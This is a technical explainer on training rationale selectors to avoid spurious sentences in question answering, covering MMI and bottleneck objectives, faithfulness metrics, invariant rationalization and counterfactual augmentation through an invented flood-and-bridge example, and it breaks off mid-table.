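# Training rationale selectors to ignore spurious sentences in question answering

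## How a model selects sentences and why it selects the wrong ones

Question answering systems answer questions about a given document. Most are neural networks that process the whole document at once, and their output doesn't show which passage the answer came from. Rationale selection is meant to provide this information by using two networks. A selector picks a small part of the document, and a predictor answers the question from that part alone. The selected part, usually one or more sentences, is called the rationale, and users can read it alongside the answer as the reason for it.

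Most of this work trains the selector only on the answers, without labels for the right sentences. A choice of sentences counts as good if the predictor can get the answer from them. But a sentence can help predict the answer without supporting it, because it tends to occur in documents where the answer is yes. Such sentences are called spurious. Researchers have proposed quite different ways to train selectors to leave them out, but tested several of the best-known methods on beer and film reviews, not on question answering.

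### Selecting, then answering

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced the design, here applied to sentences. For a document x with sentences x₁, …, xₙ, the selector gives each sentence a probability and samples a mask m₁, …, mₙ of 0s and 1s from these probabilities. The rationale is the product z = m ⊙ x, which keeps the sentences whose mask entry is 1 and removes the rest. The predictor then computes the answer from z. In question answering, the question itself stays unmasked because the predictor needs it to answer.

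The 2016 system selected individual words. Its main task was to predict star ratings from beer reviews, which rate a beer's appearance, smell, palate and taste separately. Training minimised the squared error of the predicted rating plus two penalties, one on the number of selected words and one on the number of switches between selected and unselected words. The second penalty favours phrases over scattered words.

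Of the words selected for appearance, 96.3% were in sentences that annotators had marked as being about appearance. The figure was 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate. A comparison model that weighted all the words instead of selecting some scored 80.6%, 88.4% and 65.3%. But Lei and colleagues had first filtered the data to reduce the correlation between ratings. Reviewers who like how a beer looks usually like how it smells too, and the ratings of any two aspects had an average correlation of 63.5%. Expecting this to confuse the model, they fitted a simple regression that predicted each rating from the others, and kept the reviews whose ratings it predicted worst, some 80,000 to 90,000 per aspect out of about 1.5 million. They left out taste because, even after this filtering, it was too closely correlated with the overall score.

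The design's inventors first demonstrated it on data from which they had already removed much of the spurious correlation. They could do this because reviewers had rated each competing aspect separately. Question-answering datasets rarely include anything like these ratings.

### What the training rewards

The usual training goal is the maximum mutual information (MMI) objective. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Rationalization*, write it as

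max I(Y; Z) over masks m in S, where Z = m ⊙ X

Here Y is the answer, X the document, and S the set of masks that respect a length limit. The mutual information I(Y; Z) equals H(Y) − H(Y | Z), where H is entropy, or uncertainty measured in bits. It measures how much knowing the rationale Z reduces uncertainty about the answer. *Learning to Explain* (2018) had already proposed mutual information as the criterion for choosing features separately for each input. Without the length limit, the whole document would be an optimal rationale, because extra text never lowers the mutual information.

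Because H(Y) is fixed by the data, maximising I(Y; Z) means minimising H(Y | Z). In practice, training minimises the predictor's cross-entropy instead, which is the average negative log probability that the predictor assigns to the correct answer. Both networks train together on this loss plus the length constraint, and neither term measures whether the selected text supports the answer.

Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, built a version for whole sentences. An information bottleneck is a representation that carries as much as possible about the answer and as little as possible about the rest of the input. Their loss is

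E( −log q(y | m ⊙ x) ) + β Σⱼ KL( p(mⱼ | x) ‖ r(mⱼ) )

The expectation E is over masks drawn from the selector. The term inside it is the answer loss, where q is the predictor's probability for the correct answer. The sum is a penalty on the mask distribution, weighted by β. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the selector's probability of keeping sentence j is from a fixed prior probability π, which is the same for every sentence. If annotators usually mark a fifth of a document as evidence, π = 0.2 is a natural choice. After training, the system keeps the highest-scoring sentences, up to a fraction π of the document.

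The choice between 0 and 1 for each mask entry has no useful derivative. Lei and colleagues therefore sampled masks and weighted the gradient of each mask's log-probability by that mask's loss (the REINFORCE method). Paranjape and colleagues found this method unstable, so they let each mask entry take a value between 0 and 1 during training, computed from the selector's probability plus random noise (the Gumbel-Softmax method).

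### The bridge: an invented example

Take the question "Did the flood close the bridge?" and this document, invented for the purpose:

- *Closure:* The county closed the bridge on Monday night after floodwater covered the deck.
- *Detour:* Drivers took the long way round through Milton on Tuesday.
- *Schools:* Schools in the valley stayed shut.
- *History:* The bridge dates from 1962.

The closure sentence answers the question and gives the cause. The detour sentence reports a consequence. A reader might guess from it that the bridge was closed, but roadworks also cause detours, and the sentence does not mention a flood. School closures usually accompany bridge closures because heavy rain causes both. The age of the bridge is irrelevant to the question.

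Suppose the training set has 1,000 such documents, half with the answer yes. Each has one sentence on each of the four subjects, but the content varies: in other documents the bridge stays open, traffic runs as usual, the schools open, the bridge is newer. Local bulletins also go out of date, so that even the sentence about the bridge is wrong one time in ten. The made-up counts are these:

| Sentence | In documents with answer yes (of 500) | In documents with answer no (of 500) | Share of yes when it occurs | Information about the answer |
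| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closure | 450 | 50 | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Detour | 450 | 50 | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Schools | 450 | 50 | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| History | 250 | 250 | 50% | 0 bits |

With a limit of one sentence, the MMI objective rules out the history sentence and scores the other three equally. A predictor given only whether the schools shut is right 900 times in 1,000, as is one given only what happened to the bridge. The bottleneck penalty doesn't separate them either. With π = 0.25, the penalty for keeping one sentence for certain and dropping the other three is β × 2.25 (in natural-log units), whichever sentence is kept.

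The example follows a construction by Chang and colleagues in which a cause of the label, a consequence of it and a feature only correlated with it each predict the label with probability 0.9. They illustrate this with a beer review that has a high score for smell. The passage on smell explains the score, but the overall verdict and the passage on palate also predict it.

An exact tie is contrived, but a model can still select the wrong sentence when the true evidence is slightly more informative, because training estimates the mutual information from samples. *Iterative Counterfactual Data Augmentation* (2025) attributes a rationale network's occasional selection of the wrong signal to this estimation, together with a strong correlation between spurious text and label. The spurious sentence can also be more informative than the true evidence. If the schools shut in 470 of the yes documents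 and 30 of the no documents, that sentence carries 0.67 bits, and the objective favours it over the closure. More data of the same kind would not correct this. Correcting it requires information beyond the pooled frequencies, such as in which parts of the data the correlations differ.

Selecting more sentences does not solve the problem. If the sentences' errors are independent given the answer, the closure and detour sentences together carry 0.74 bits, only 0.21 bits more than the closure sentence alone. Adding the schools sentence instead of the detour would give the same gain. In *Breaking Free from MMI*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025) describe these diminishing returns as a general weakness of the objective. Once the selector has found part of the rationale, finding the rest raises the mutual information only marginally. This matters most for questions whose evidence lies in several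 sentences, because the second piece of real evidence then competes with every spurious sentence in the document for a small gain.

The spurious correlations described so far were in the documents, but the selector can also create one. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes the extreme case, which it calls degeneration. The selector works out the label from the full text, then keeps only the first word if the label is 0 and only the last word if it is 1. The predictor gets every answer right and the rationale is as short as possible, but the rationale doesn't explain the answer. In the bridge documents, the selector could return the history sentence for yes and the traffic sentence for no.

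Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, argue that milder forms arise even in clean data. They trained a selector on reviews of beer aroma with no objective except to keep about 10% of the text, so its choices were in effect random. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training reviews. A predictor trained on full reviews got only about 58% from the same fragments, so the fragments held little real sentiment. But the 95% accuracy did not carry over to the validation set, and a predictor that had memorised its training fragments would show the same pattern. The experiment is good evidence that high training accuracy does not show that a rationale is sound, but weaker evidence about how often selectors build such codes when they train normally.

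### Faithful, plausible, well founded

A displayed sentence can be wrong in two ways, which the literature often conflates. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its prediction. They regard faithfulness as a matter of degree. Researchers usually test the plausibility of selected sentences by measuring their agreement with gold evidence, the sentences that annotators marked as supporting the correct answer. Separately, a rationale is well founded if the text that the model relied on supports the answer.

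Suppose the system selects the school sentence and answers yes from it. The rationale is faithful because the answer did depend on that sentence, but the sentence is spurious. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that MMI can likewise select features that faithfully reflect the model's behaviour but don't explain the true label.

The opposite failure is harder to notice. A selector could return the sentence about the bridge whenever the schools are shut and the sentence about traffic whenever they are open, while the predictor answers yes to any sentence about the bridge. On the example document, the user reads that the county closed the bridge, sees the answer yes, and has no reason to suspect a problem. The rationale is plausible, but the answer depended on the schools being shut, and it would still have been yes if the displayed sentence had said that the bridge stayed open. For a rationale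 to be both faithful and well founded, the system has to select the closure sentence and the answer has to depend on what that sentence states.

The select-then-answer design guarantees that unselected sentences never reach the predictor, but the selector has processed them, and its choice can carry information about them. Many papers nevertheless hold that the design rules out unfaithfulness. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets with human-marked evidence, call models of this type "inherently faithful", with a footnote that this assumes independent networks for selecting and answering. They therefore report only how well these models agree with annotators. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) still describes faithfulness as guaranteed by the design. Jacovi and Goldberg warn against accepting such claims without a test, and the selector that watches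 the schools shows why.

Most remedies for spurious sentences target what the model relies on. If a method moves the selector from the school sentence to the closure sentence, the rationale becomes better founded and agrees more with the gold evidence. But both rationales may have been equally faithful, so higher agreement alone doesn't show that faithfulness has improved.

DeYoung and colleagues proposed two measures meant to test faithfulness directly. Let m(x)ⱼ be the probability that a model gives to its predicted answer j from the whole input x, and let r be the rationale. Then

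comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x ∖ r)ⱼ

sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

where x ∖ r is the input with the rationale taken out. Comprehensiveness is the drop in confidence after removing the rationale, and should be high. Sufficiency is the drop after removing everything else, and should, despite its name, be low.

Two hypothetical models for the bridge example accept documents of any length. One has learned to rely on the text about the schools, and the other on the text about the closure. Given the full document, both assign "yes" a probability of 0.95.

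| Model relies on | Rationale displayed | Probability of yes without it | Probability of yes from it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Schools | Schools | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.02 |
| Schools | Closure | 0.94 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.43 |
| Closure | Closure | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.01 |

The school sentence scores as well for the model that relies on schools as the closure sentence does for the model that relies on the closure. That is the right result for a measure of faithfulness, and it means that good scores on both measures cannot show that a rationale is free of spurious sentences. The middle row is the plausible but unfaithful case, which agreement with annotators would rate as perfect. (Whether the two measures track faithfulness reliably on real models is disputed.)

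Both terms come from *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, where they mean something slightly different. There, comprehensiveness is the condition on the data that the text outside the rationale must leave more uncertainty about the answer than the rationale does, by some fixed margin. This rules out degenerate codes, because under such a code all the useful text lies outside the rationale. It does not help against the school sentence. If the selector keeps only the closure sentence, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, while the detour and school sentences outside the rationale together leave only 0.26. The correct rationale therefore fails the condition, and the selector can meet it only by including at least one sentence that is not evidence.

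### The datasets, and how far selection falls short

Four datasets recur in the experiments on question answering and its near relatives.

- **MultiRC**, from Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Beyond the Surface*, has more than 6,500 questions that a reader can answer only by combining several sentences of a paragraph, and ERASER turns each pair of question and candidate answer into a true-or-false item.
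- **FEVER**, from Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, is a fact-checking dataset of 185,445 claims that annotators judged supported, refuted or undecidable from Wikipedia, marking the evidence sentences for the first two labels, which are the only ones ERASER keeps.
- **SQuAD**, from Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, has more than 100,000 questions whose answers are segments of a Wikipedia passage, with no marked evidence, so that Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, count the sentence containing the answer as gold.
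- **HotpotQA**, from Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, has about 113,000 questions that mostly require two Wikipedia paragraphs, with the supporting sentences marked and, in one setting, eight retrieved distractor paragraphs mixed in.

Paranjape and colleagues tested their bottleneck selector on the ERASER versions of FEVER and MultiRC, among others. All scores below are F1 scores out of 100. The evidence score measures overlap with gold evidence. It counts an overlap of one tenth as a match, which is more lenient than ERASER's threshold of one half.

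| System | FEVER answers | FEVER evidence | MultiRC answers | MultiRC evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole document | 89.5 | 36.2 | 66.8 | 29.2 |
| Bottleneck selector, no evidence labels | 84.7 | 45.5 | 62.1 | 24.3 |
| Same selector, gold evidence for 25% of training examples | 88.8 | 66.6 | 66.4 | 54.4 |
| Gold evidence only, in training and testing | 91.8 | – | 76.6 | – |

On MultiRC, a predictor given only the gold sentences beats one given the whole document by almost ten points. The gold sentences are therefore enough to answer from, and the selector's shortfall comes largely from picking other sentences. Annotators marked the evidence after settling on an answer, so their choice of sentences may hint at that answer, and the gold-sentence score is probably a little high. The selector trained without evidence labels comes within five points of the full-document model on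 MultiRC answers, but its selections agree poorly with the annotators'. Labeling the evidence in a quarter of the training examples more than doubles that agreement, which is a large gain for the cost of having people mark the sentences.

Paranjape and colleagues examined the system's mistakes by hand. In one case, the claim was that unforced labour is a reason for human trafficking, and the article named forced labour. The system answered that the article supports the claim, an error the researchers attributed to shallow word matching. Another error comes from the film reviews in the same benchmark. The critic disliked *Babe: Pig in the City* but began by praising the original *Babe*, and the system used the praise for the earlier film as evidence that the review was positive.

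## Requiring the same relation to hold in every environment

In the bridge documents, the closure and school sentences predict the answer equally well. But suppose the 1,000 documents come from two counties, 500 from each, and the answer is yes for half of each county's documents. In the first county the schools stand on the flood plain and shut when the river rises. In the second they stand on a hill and often shut for snow. The counts might then be:

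| Sentence | County | In documents with answer yes (of 250) | In documents with answer no (of 250) | Share of yes when it occurs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closure | First | 225 | 25 | 90% |
| Closure | Second | 225 | 25 | 90% |
| Schools | First | 240 | 10 | 96% |
| Schools | Second | 210 | 40 | 84% |

The totals are still 450 and 50 for both sentences, so only the split by county shows that the closure sentence has a stable relation to the answer and the school sentence does not.

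Subsets of this kind are called environments. Chang and colleagues used the difference to build a training method called invariant rationalization (INVRAT). It trains rationale selectors using an idea from invariant risk minimization (IRM), a general training method that Arjovsky and colleagues proposed in 2019.

### The constraint and the three networks

INVRAT adds one condition to the MMI objective:

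max I(Y; Z) over masks m in S, subject to Y ⊥ E | Z

E is the environment and ⊥ stands for independence. The condition is that, for anyone who already knows the rationale Z, the environment carries no further information about the answer Y. In terms of entropy,

H(Y | Z, E) = H(Y | Z)

The left side cannot exceed the right, because extra information cannot raise average uncertainty. The gap between them measures how badly a rationale violates the condition.

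Two predictors estimate the two entropies. The environment-agnostic predictor fᵢ receives only the rationale, and the environment-aware predictor fₑ receives the rationale and the environment label. Each minimises its own cross-entropy ℓ:

Lᵢ = min E[ ℓ(Y; fᵢ(Z)) ]

Lₑ = min E[ ℓ(Y; fₑ(Z, E)) ]

The third network is the selector, which minimises

Lᵢ + λ h(Lᵢ − Lₑ)

where h is an increasing convex function such as h(t) = max(0, t), and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The selector thus cooperates with fᵢ and competes with fₑ, and training alternates between them. After training, fᵢ gives the answers, so new documents need no environment label.

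If the selector keeps the school sentence, fᵢ can learn only the pooled figure of 90%, which gives a loss of 0.47 bits. The other predictor learns 96% for the first county and 84% for the second, for an average loss of 0.44 bits. It does better only because the sentence's relation to the answer differs between the counties, so a gap between the two losses indicates a spurious rationale. With the closure sentence, both predictors have a loss of 0.47 bits, so there is no gap. At λ = 1, the selector's total is 0.50 for the school sentence and 0.47 for the closure sentence. Any positive λ would also favor the closure sentence, because fᵢ has the same loss with either one.

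### A binary example

Chang and colleagues illustrate the idea with three binary features, a setup that the bridge example follows. X₁ causes the label Y, which equals X₁ with probability 0.9. Y in turn causes X₂, which equals Y with probability 0.9. X₃ copies X₁ and X₂ when they agree and is 0 or 1 with equal probability when they differ. In the first environment, X₁ is 1 with probability 0.5, and each feature predicts Y correctly with probability 0.9. The second environment differs only in that X₁ is 1 with probability 0.6.

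The label is then 1 more often:

P(Y=1) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

Bayes' rule gives the new relation between X₂ and the label:

P(Y=1 | X₂=1) = (0.9 × 0.58) / (0.9 × 0.58 + 0.1 × 0.42) = 0.522 / 0.564 ≈ 0.926

P(Y=0 | X₂=0) = (0.9 × 0.42) / (0.9 × 0.42 + 0.1 × 0.58) = 0.378 / 0.436 ≈ 0.867

| Feature | First environment, P(Y=1 given 1) and P(Y=0 given 0) | Second environment, same two probabilities |
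| --- | --- | --- |
| X₁, the cause | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.9 and 0.9 |
| X₂, the consequence | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.926 and 0.867 |
| X₃, only correlated | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.912 and 0.883 |

So a small shift in how common the cause is leaves the cause's own relation to the label alone and disturbs the other two.

The disturbance is tiny, however. If half the data come from each environment, the environment label adds about 0.0017 bits of information about Y beyond what X₂ provides, and 0.0004 bits beyond what X₃ provides. In the pooled data, X₂ also has a lower loss than X₁ by about 0.0017 bits, so λ must be at least roughly 1 for the selector to choose X₁, the cause. With 1,000 documents, an environment-aware predictor would gain about 0.0014 bits on average by fitting chance differences, even when the rationale is X₁. The example works with unlimited data, but a real selector needs environments that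 differ a good deal more.

The environments must also differ in the right way for the test to work. The test rejects X₂ here only because the label is more common in one environment. In both counties, the answer is yes half the time, so a detour sentence with counts of 225 and 25 in each would pass the test, although it reports a consequence of the closure.

### The worst-case theorem

Chang and colleagues also prove that the cause is the safest rationale if the correlations may change in the worst possible way. An adversary designs the test environment by choosing π₁, the distribution of X₁; π₂, that of X₂ given X₁ and Y; and π₃, that of X₃ given X₁ and X₂. The adversary cannot touch the relation between X₁ and Y. The theorem states that, among all subsets of the three features, Z = X₁ attains

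min over Z of max over π₁, π₂, π₃ of L_test(Z; π₁, π₂, π₃)

where L_test is the predictor's cross-entropy in the test environment. The proof is short. The adversary can always make X₂ and X₃ independent of the label. A predictor that uses them then learns nothing from them, and may lose by trusting correlations that have gone, so its loss is at least H(Y | X₁). A predictor that uses X₁ alone has exactly that loss, whatever happens to the other features.

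The result assumes that the environment never influences the label directly, that the training data are sufficient, that the predictor can represent any relation, and that training reaches the global optimum. It involves only one training environment and ranks rationales by their worst case. It does not show whether INVRAT's training would find X₁ or how many environments that would take. If future documents resemble the training documents, a predictor that also uses the consequence will be more accurate.

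### Film and beer reviews

Neither of the paper's two experiments involves questions. In the first, Chang and colleagues added a spurious signal to IMDB film reviews by putting a comma or a full stop at the start of each sentence. They split 25,000 training reviews at random into two environments. The mark matched the review's label with probability 0.9 in one environment and 0.7 in the other. (The printed formula gives both labels the same probability, presumably by mistake, since the marks would then be useless as clues.) In the test reviews the probabilities were 0.1 and 0.3, so the marks usually indicated the wrong label.

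The baseline, a reimplementation of Lei and colleagues' selector with the MMI objective, selected a planted mark in 78.24% of test reviews and classified 72.25% of all test reviews correctly. INVRAT never selected one and classified 87.05% correctly. Its accuracy was 86.65% on the validation reviews, where the marks carried no information, so it did not fall when the correlation was reversed in the test reviews. This is better evidence that INVRAT did not rely on the marks than their absence from its selections, because a selector that used the marks to decide which words to pass on, even without selecting them, should have lost accuracy when the correlation reversed.

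However, the conditions were favourable because the two environments differed in exactly the correlation the method was supposed to remove, and the researchers tuned both systems on reviews in which that correlation was absent.

The correlations in the beer reviews were natural. Here the researchers trained on the kind of review that Lei and colleagues had filtered out, and ranked the reviews by the error of a similar regression, which left out the overall score. The quarter of reviews with the smallest errors supplied one environment and the next quarter the other, with 5,000 reviews each, half of them positive. Each system selected one continuous stretch of 10, 20 or 30 words. The comparison included the three-player system from *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, which adds an opponent that tries to predict the label from the unselected text. About 1,000 reviews had sentence annotations,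 and the F1 scores for agreement with them were:

| Aspect | Words selected | MMI baseline | Three-player system | INVRAT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Appearance | 10 | 8.07 | 9.50 | 29.43 |
| Appearance | 20 | 12.31 | 14.47 | 53.48 |
| Appearance | 30 | 29.29 | 14.03 | 60.70 |
| Aroma | 10 | 20.30 | 32.57 | 32.36 |
| Aroma | 20 | 34.25 | 35.81 | 42.62 |
| Aroma | 30 | 48.02 | 39.67 | 53.75 |
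| Palate | 10 | 21.40 | 10.65 | 24.86 |
| Palate | 20 | 21.60 | 22.63 | 48.00 |
| Palate | 30 | 24.47 | 28.18 | 33.87 |

INVRAT is ahead in every comparison except aroma at 10 words, where the three-player system leads by 0.21 points. Its gain on appearance is very large. Only 13.5% of the words the MMI baseline selected at length 10 were about appearance, compared with 96.3% for Lei and colleagues' original system on filtered data. Those two systems differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that much of the 2016 result came from the filtering.

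Validation accuracy was a poor guide to agreement with annotators. On appearance at 20 words, the three-player system had higher accuracy than INVRAT (82.56% against 81.30%) but much lower agreement (14.47 against 53.48). The palate scores are harder to interpret, since INVRAT's falls by 14 points when the selection grows from 20 to 30 words, and the paper gives no spread over repeated runs. In a separate test, crowdworkers saw only the selected words and guessed which aspect was being described. They guessed best from INVRAT's selections at every length.

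Chang and colleagues write that INVRAT can rule out unwanted features without advance knowledge of them. The training objective does not require this knowledge, but they used it to build the environments in both experiments. In one, they had added the punctuation themselves, and in the other, the beer reviews came with ratings for every competing aspect.

### Toxic tweets

Chuang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization*, applied the method to a dataset of about 32,000 toxic and 54,000 harmless tweets. Classifiers trained on such data tend to flag harmless tweets that mention a minority group or use African American English. One version of the system used a word list to sort tweets into environments, according to whether they contained a non-offensive identity term, an offensive identity term, another offensive word, or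 none of these. The other used a topic model to assign tweets to four dialect environments. The table shows the percentage of harmless tweets that each system flagged as toxic, averaged over three runs. In the first system, RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, classifies the whole tweet.

| Tweets with | RoBERTa | INVRAT, word-list environments | INVRAT, dialect environments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
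| Non-offensive identity terms | 8.4 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Offensive identity terms | 81.0 | 76.2 | 71.4 |
| Other offensive words | 63.4 | 61.1 | 57.9 |
| African American English | 16.9 | 19.6 | 14.0 |

Overall F1 fell only from 91.7 to 91.0. On tweets with non-offensive identity terms, it fell from 90.1 to about 86 because the system missed more toxic tweets, even though it raised fewer false alarms. The choice of checkpoint also helped INVRAT, since the researchers took the one with the fewest false alarms among those within 3% of the best F1 on development data.

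Training with the word-list environments made the dialect bias worse. More surprisingly, the dialect environments reduced false alarms on offensive words more than the word-list environments did, possibly because a rationale containing a listed word already reveals which environment the tweet belongs to. The environment label would then give the environment-aware predictor no new information, so the penalty would not discourage selecting that word.

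Chuang and colleagues did not measure the rationales against human evidence labels, and their examples are not encouraging. INVRAT correctly classified three harmless tweets that the baseline had flagged, but it did so from the words "keeps", "blame" and "have". It tended to select nothing in tweets that were easy to recognise as harmless. The classifier may be fairer, but a user cannot tell from the word "have" why a tweet is harmless.

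### What could serve as an environment for questions

No published work appears to test INVRAT on question answering over text. Its condition carries over easily to this task, but suitable environments are harder to find. The condition requires the answer to be independent of the environment given the rationale and the question, Y ⊥ E | Z, Q.

Researchers can split documents by publisher, region, date or topic, and questions by type or annotator. Each split exposes only the correlations that differ between its groups. A split by county could expose the school sentence as spurious, but would do little to expose a habit that all the annotators shared, such as writing questions about whatever comes first in the document so that the answer is yes.

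INVRAT cannot detect a spurious relation that is equally strong in every environment. If the school sentence had appeared in 225 yes documents and 25 no documents in both counties, the gap would be zero and the school and closure sentences would tie again. INVRAT also cannot detect a code between selector and predictor that works equally well in every environment.

The constraint can also penalize the right sentence. Suppose the sentence about the bridge is right 95% of the time in the first county, which keeps its bulletins up to date, and 85% of the time in the second. Knowing the county then adds 0.02 bits of information about the answer beyond what that sentence provides. If the school sentence is right 90% of the time in both counties, INVRAT selects the school sentence. Chang and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the relation between cause and label never changes, but the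 reliability of written evidence often depends on who wrote it.

A sentence's wording can also reveal its environment. The school sentence reads "Schools in the valley stayed shut", which identifies the county if the valley lies in the first one. With the original counts, the environment-agnostic predictor could then learn 96% for the valley and 84% elsewhere without receiving a county label. The gap vanishes, the loss drops to 0.44 bits, and the selector picks the school sentence over the closure, whose loss is 0.47. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) state the general point formally in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, which is that invariance compares environments only on representations that occur in both. Preventing this would require masking the names of places, people and publishers before training, and even then style might reveal the source.

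For the same reason, deleting a suspected sentence from half the documents does not create useful environments. *RORA* (2024), which proposes a way to evaluate written explanations, describes a case where leaked hints of the answer appear in one environment and are masked in the other. A single classifier that gives weight to both the hint and the legitimate reason is optimal in both environments, so IRM does not penalize using the hint.

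Another approach creates environments by recombining examples. In *Discovering Invariant Rationales for Graph Neural Networks*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) say a major problem is that standard training sets don't come divided into environments. Their system splits each graph into a rationale and a remainder, swaps in remainders from other graphs, and penalises both the average loss and its variance across swaps.

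*Invariant Grounding for Video Question Answering* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar method to questions about videos, the nearest thing to a test on question answering. In its main example, a man jumps beside a running track, but most training videos with a track have the answer "race". The system selects some of a video's 16 clips and replaces the rest with clips from other videos. Besides the usual answer loss, one loss penalizes any change in the answer after the replacement, and another penalizes being able to predict the answer from the unselected clips. The same condition appears in *Causality Model for Semantic Understanding on Videos* (2025), which calls the unselected clips the environment.

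Accuracy rose from 36.1% to 40.8% on MSVD-QA and from 36.3% to 38.3% on the larger MSRVTT-QA. Selecting clips without the two extra losses gave 36.0% and 36.7%, so the improvement came almost entirely from those losses. But Li and colleagues measured only answer accuracy. They show a few examples of selected clips, all from correctly answered questions, and consider the selection imprecise in one of them.

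The reasoning also has a gap. If the selector wrongly picks the track, every replacement leaves the track in place and the answer stays the same, so the consistency loss does not penalize the choice. Only the loss on the unselected clips does, because they now include the jump. But that loss penalizes the correct choice equally, because the track is then among the unselected clips.

### What the critiques of invariant risk minimization imply

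IRM searches for a representation of the input on which one classifier is optimal in every environment. This objective is hard to optimise, so the practical version (IRMv1) uses a linear classifier and penalises the squared gradient of each environment's loss with respect to that classifier.

Kamath and colleagues show that the linear restriction can make IRM perform worse than ordinary training. In their example, one binary feature matches the label 90% of the time in every environment. Another matches it 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time at test time. The squared-error loss at test time is 0.18 for the truly invariant predictor, 0.28 for ordinary training and 0.38 for the linear version of IRM, which relies on the unstable feature even more than ordinary training does. Adding similar environments doesn't help.

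INVRAT should not have this fault, because it compares two full neural predictors and is not restricted to linear ones. Another of their results is more worrying for INVRAT. In a finite sample, no relation is exactly the same in every environment, so a strict constraint leaves nothing to select. When they changed a stable feature's error rate from 25% in three environments to 24.5%, 25.5% and 25.1%, with similarly small changes to the unstable feature, the linear version of IRM used neither feature and predicted zero for every input. INVRAT's soft penalty avoids this collapse if λ is well chosen, but a λ large enough to remove weak spurious relations may also penalise true ones for sampling noise.

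Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, prove that in a linear model IRM recovers the invariant predictor only if there are more environments than spurious features. Otherwise, some predictor that uses spurious features also satisfies the constraint and has a lower training loss than the invariant predictor. The proof constructs this predictor by combining features so that the differences between environments cancel out. A selector that keeps or drops whole sentences has less freedom to combine features this way, so the exact count may not apply to INVRAT. Still, a news article may contain dozens of spurious sentences, while both of Chang and colleagues' experiments used two environments and had one known source of spurious correlation.

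For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that matches the invariant one on almost all the training data but falls back on ordinary correlations in test environments far from the training environments. Similarly, in the bridge example, training would not penalise a selector that picks the closure sentence in documents from the two training counties but the school sentence in documents from a third.

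Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) provide the closest evidence from language data in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t*. They tested IRMv1 on natural language inference, where a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. In many datasets for this task, a model can guess the label from the second sentence alone, for example because contradictions tend to contain a negation. To build environments, they trained a model on only the second sentence, sorted the examples by whether this model guessed right, and mixed them so that the guess was right for 70% of the biased examples in one environment and 90% in the other. The same method could work for question answering, using a model that sees the question but not the document.

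In a toy version, IRM reached 100% test accuracy and ordinary training 0%. With real sentences, the advantage was small. On examples where the shortcut pointed to the wrong label, IRM reached 65.1% and ordinary training 62.6%, with standard deviations of 2.3 and 1.2 points across random seeds. Where the shortcut pointed to the right label, IRM scored six points lower. On two separate challenge sets, it did no better than ordinary training, and in some cases worse.

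Dranker and colleagues also found that IRM needed a strong bias, a large share of biased examples and a lot of data. With smaller training sets, ordinary training beat it on the natural biases, and some IRM runs performed no better than chance. The main comparisons used about 245,000 to 305,000 training examples. FEVER is roughly similar in size, but MultiRC is far smaller. These experiments had no selector and used IRM's gradient penalty, so they don't establish how INVRAT would perform, but they make it doubtful that the clean result with planted punctuation would carry over to a question-answering dataset.

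No choice of environments helps when a spurious feature accompanies the answer in every training document. Surner, Khelil and Bothmann (2025), in *Invariance Pair Guidance*, address this case with pairs of examples that differ only in the spurious feature, such as the same handwritten digit in two colours. During training they penalise any difference in how the model represents the two examples, and they often need pairs for less than 3% of the training data. They tested the method only on images. In the bridge example, a pair would be two copies of the document, one in which the schools are shut and one in which they are open. Someone who knows that the detail about the schools is spurious would have to write the second copy.

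## Rewriting the evidence so that the label changes

Counterfactual data augmentation also builds pairs, but it changes the evidence and the answer and leaves the rest of the document unchanged. Each unchanged sentence then appears once with each answer, so it cannot predict either one, even if nobody has noticed that it is spurious.

Rewriting the evidence requires locating it, and the training data don't mark it. Plyler, Green and Chi (2022), in *Making a (Counterfactual) Difference One Rationale at a Time*, use the guesses of an ordinary selector, trained with a predictor on the MMI objective. A text generator then rewrites only the selected words to fit the opposite label, producing a counterfactual document. Finally, they train a new selector with the same objective on the original and counterfactual documents together. The procedure needs no hand-marked evidence or handwritten counterfactuals.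 They tested it on hotel and beer reviews, not on question answering.

### What happens to the counts

Suppose the first selector always picks the closure sentence in the bridge documents. The generator reverses what that sentence reports, so that a closed bridge becomes an open one and an open bridge a closed one, and the answer changes with it. The original 1,000 documents and their 1,000 rewritten versions then give these counts:

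| Sentence | Originals, yes / no (of 500 each) | Rewritten, yes / no (of 500 each) | Together, yes / no (of 1,000 each) | Share of yes when it occurs | Information about the answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closure | 450 / 50 | 450 / 50 | 900 / 100 | 90% | 0.53 bits |
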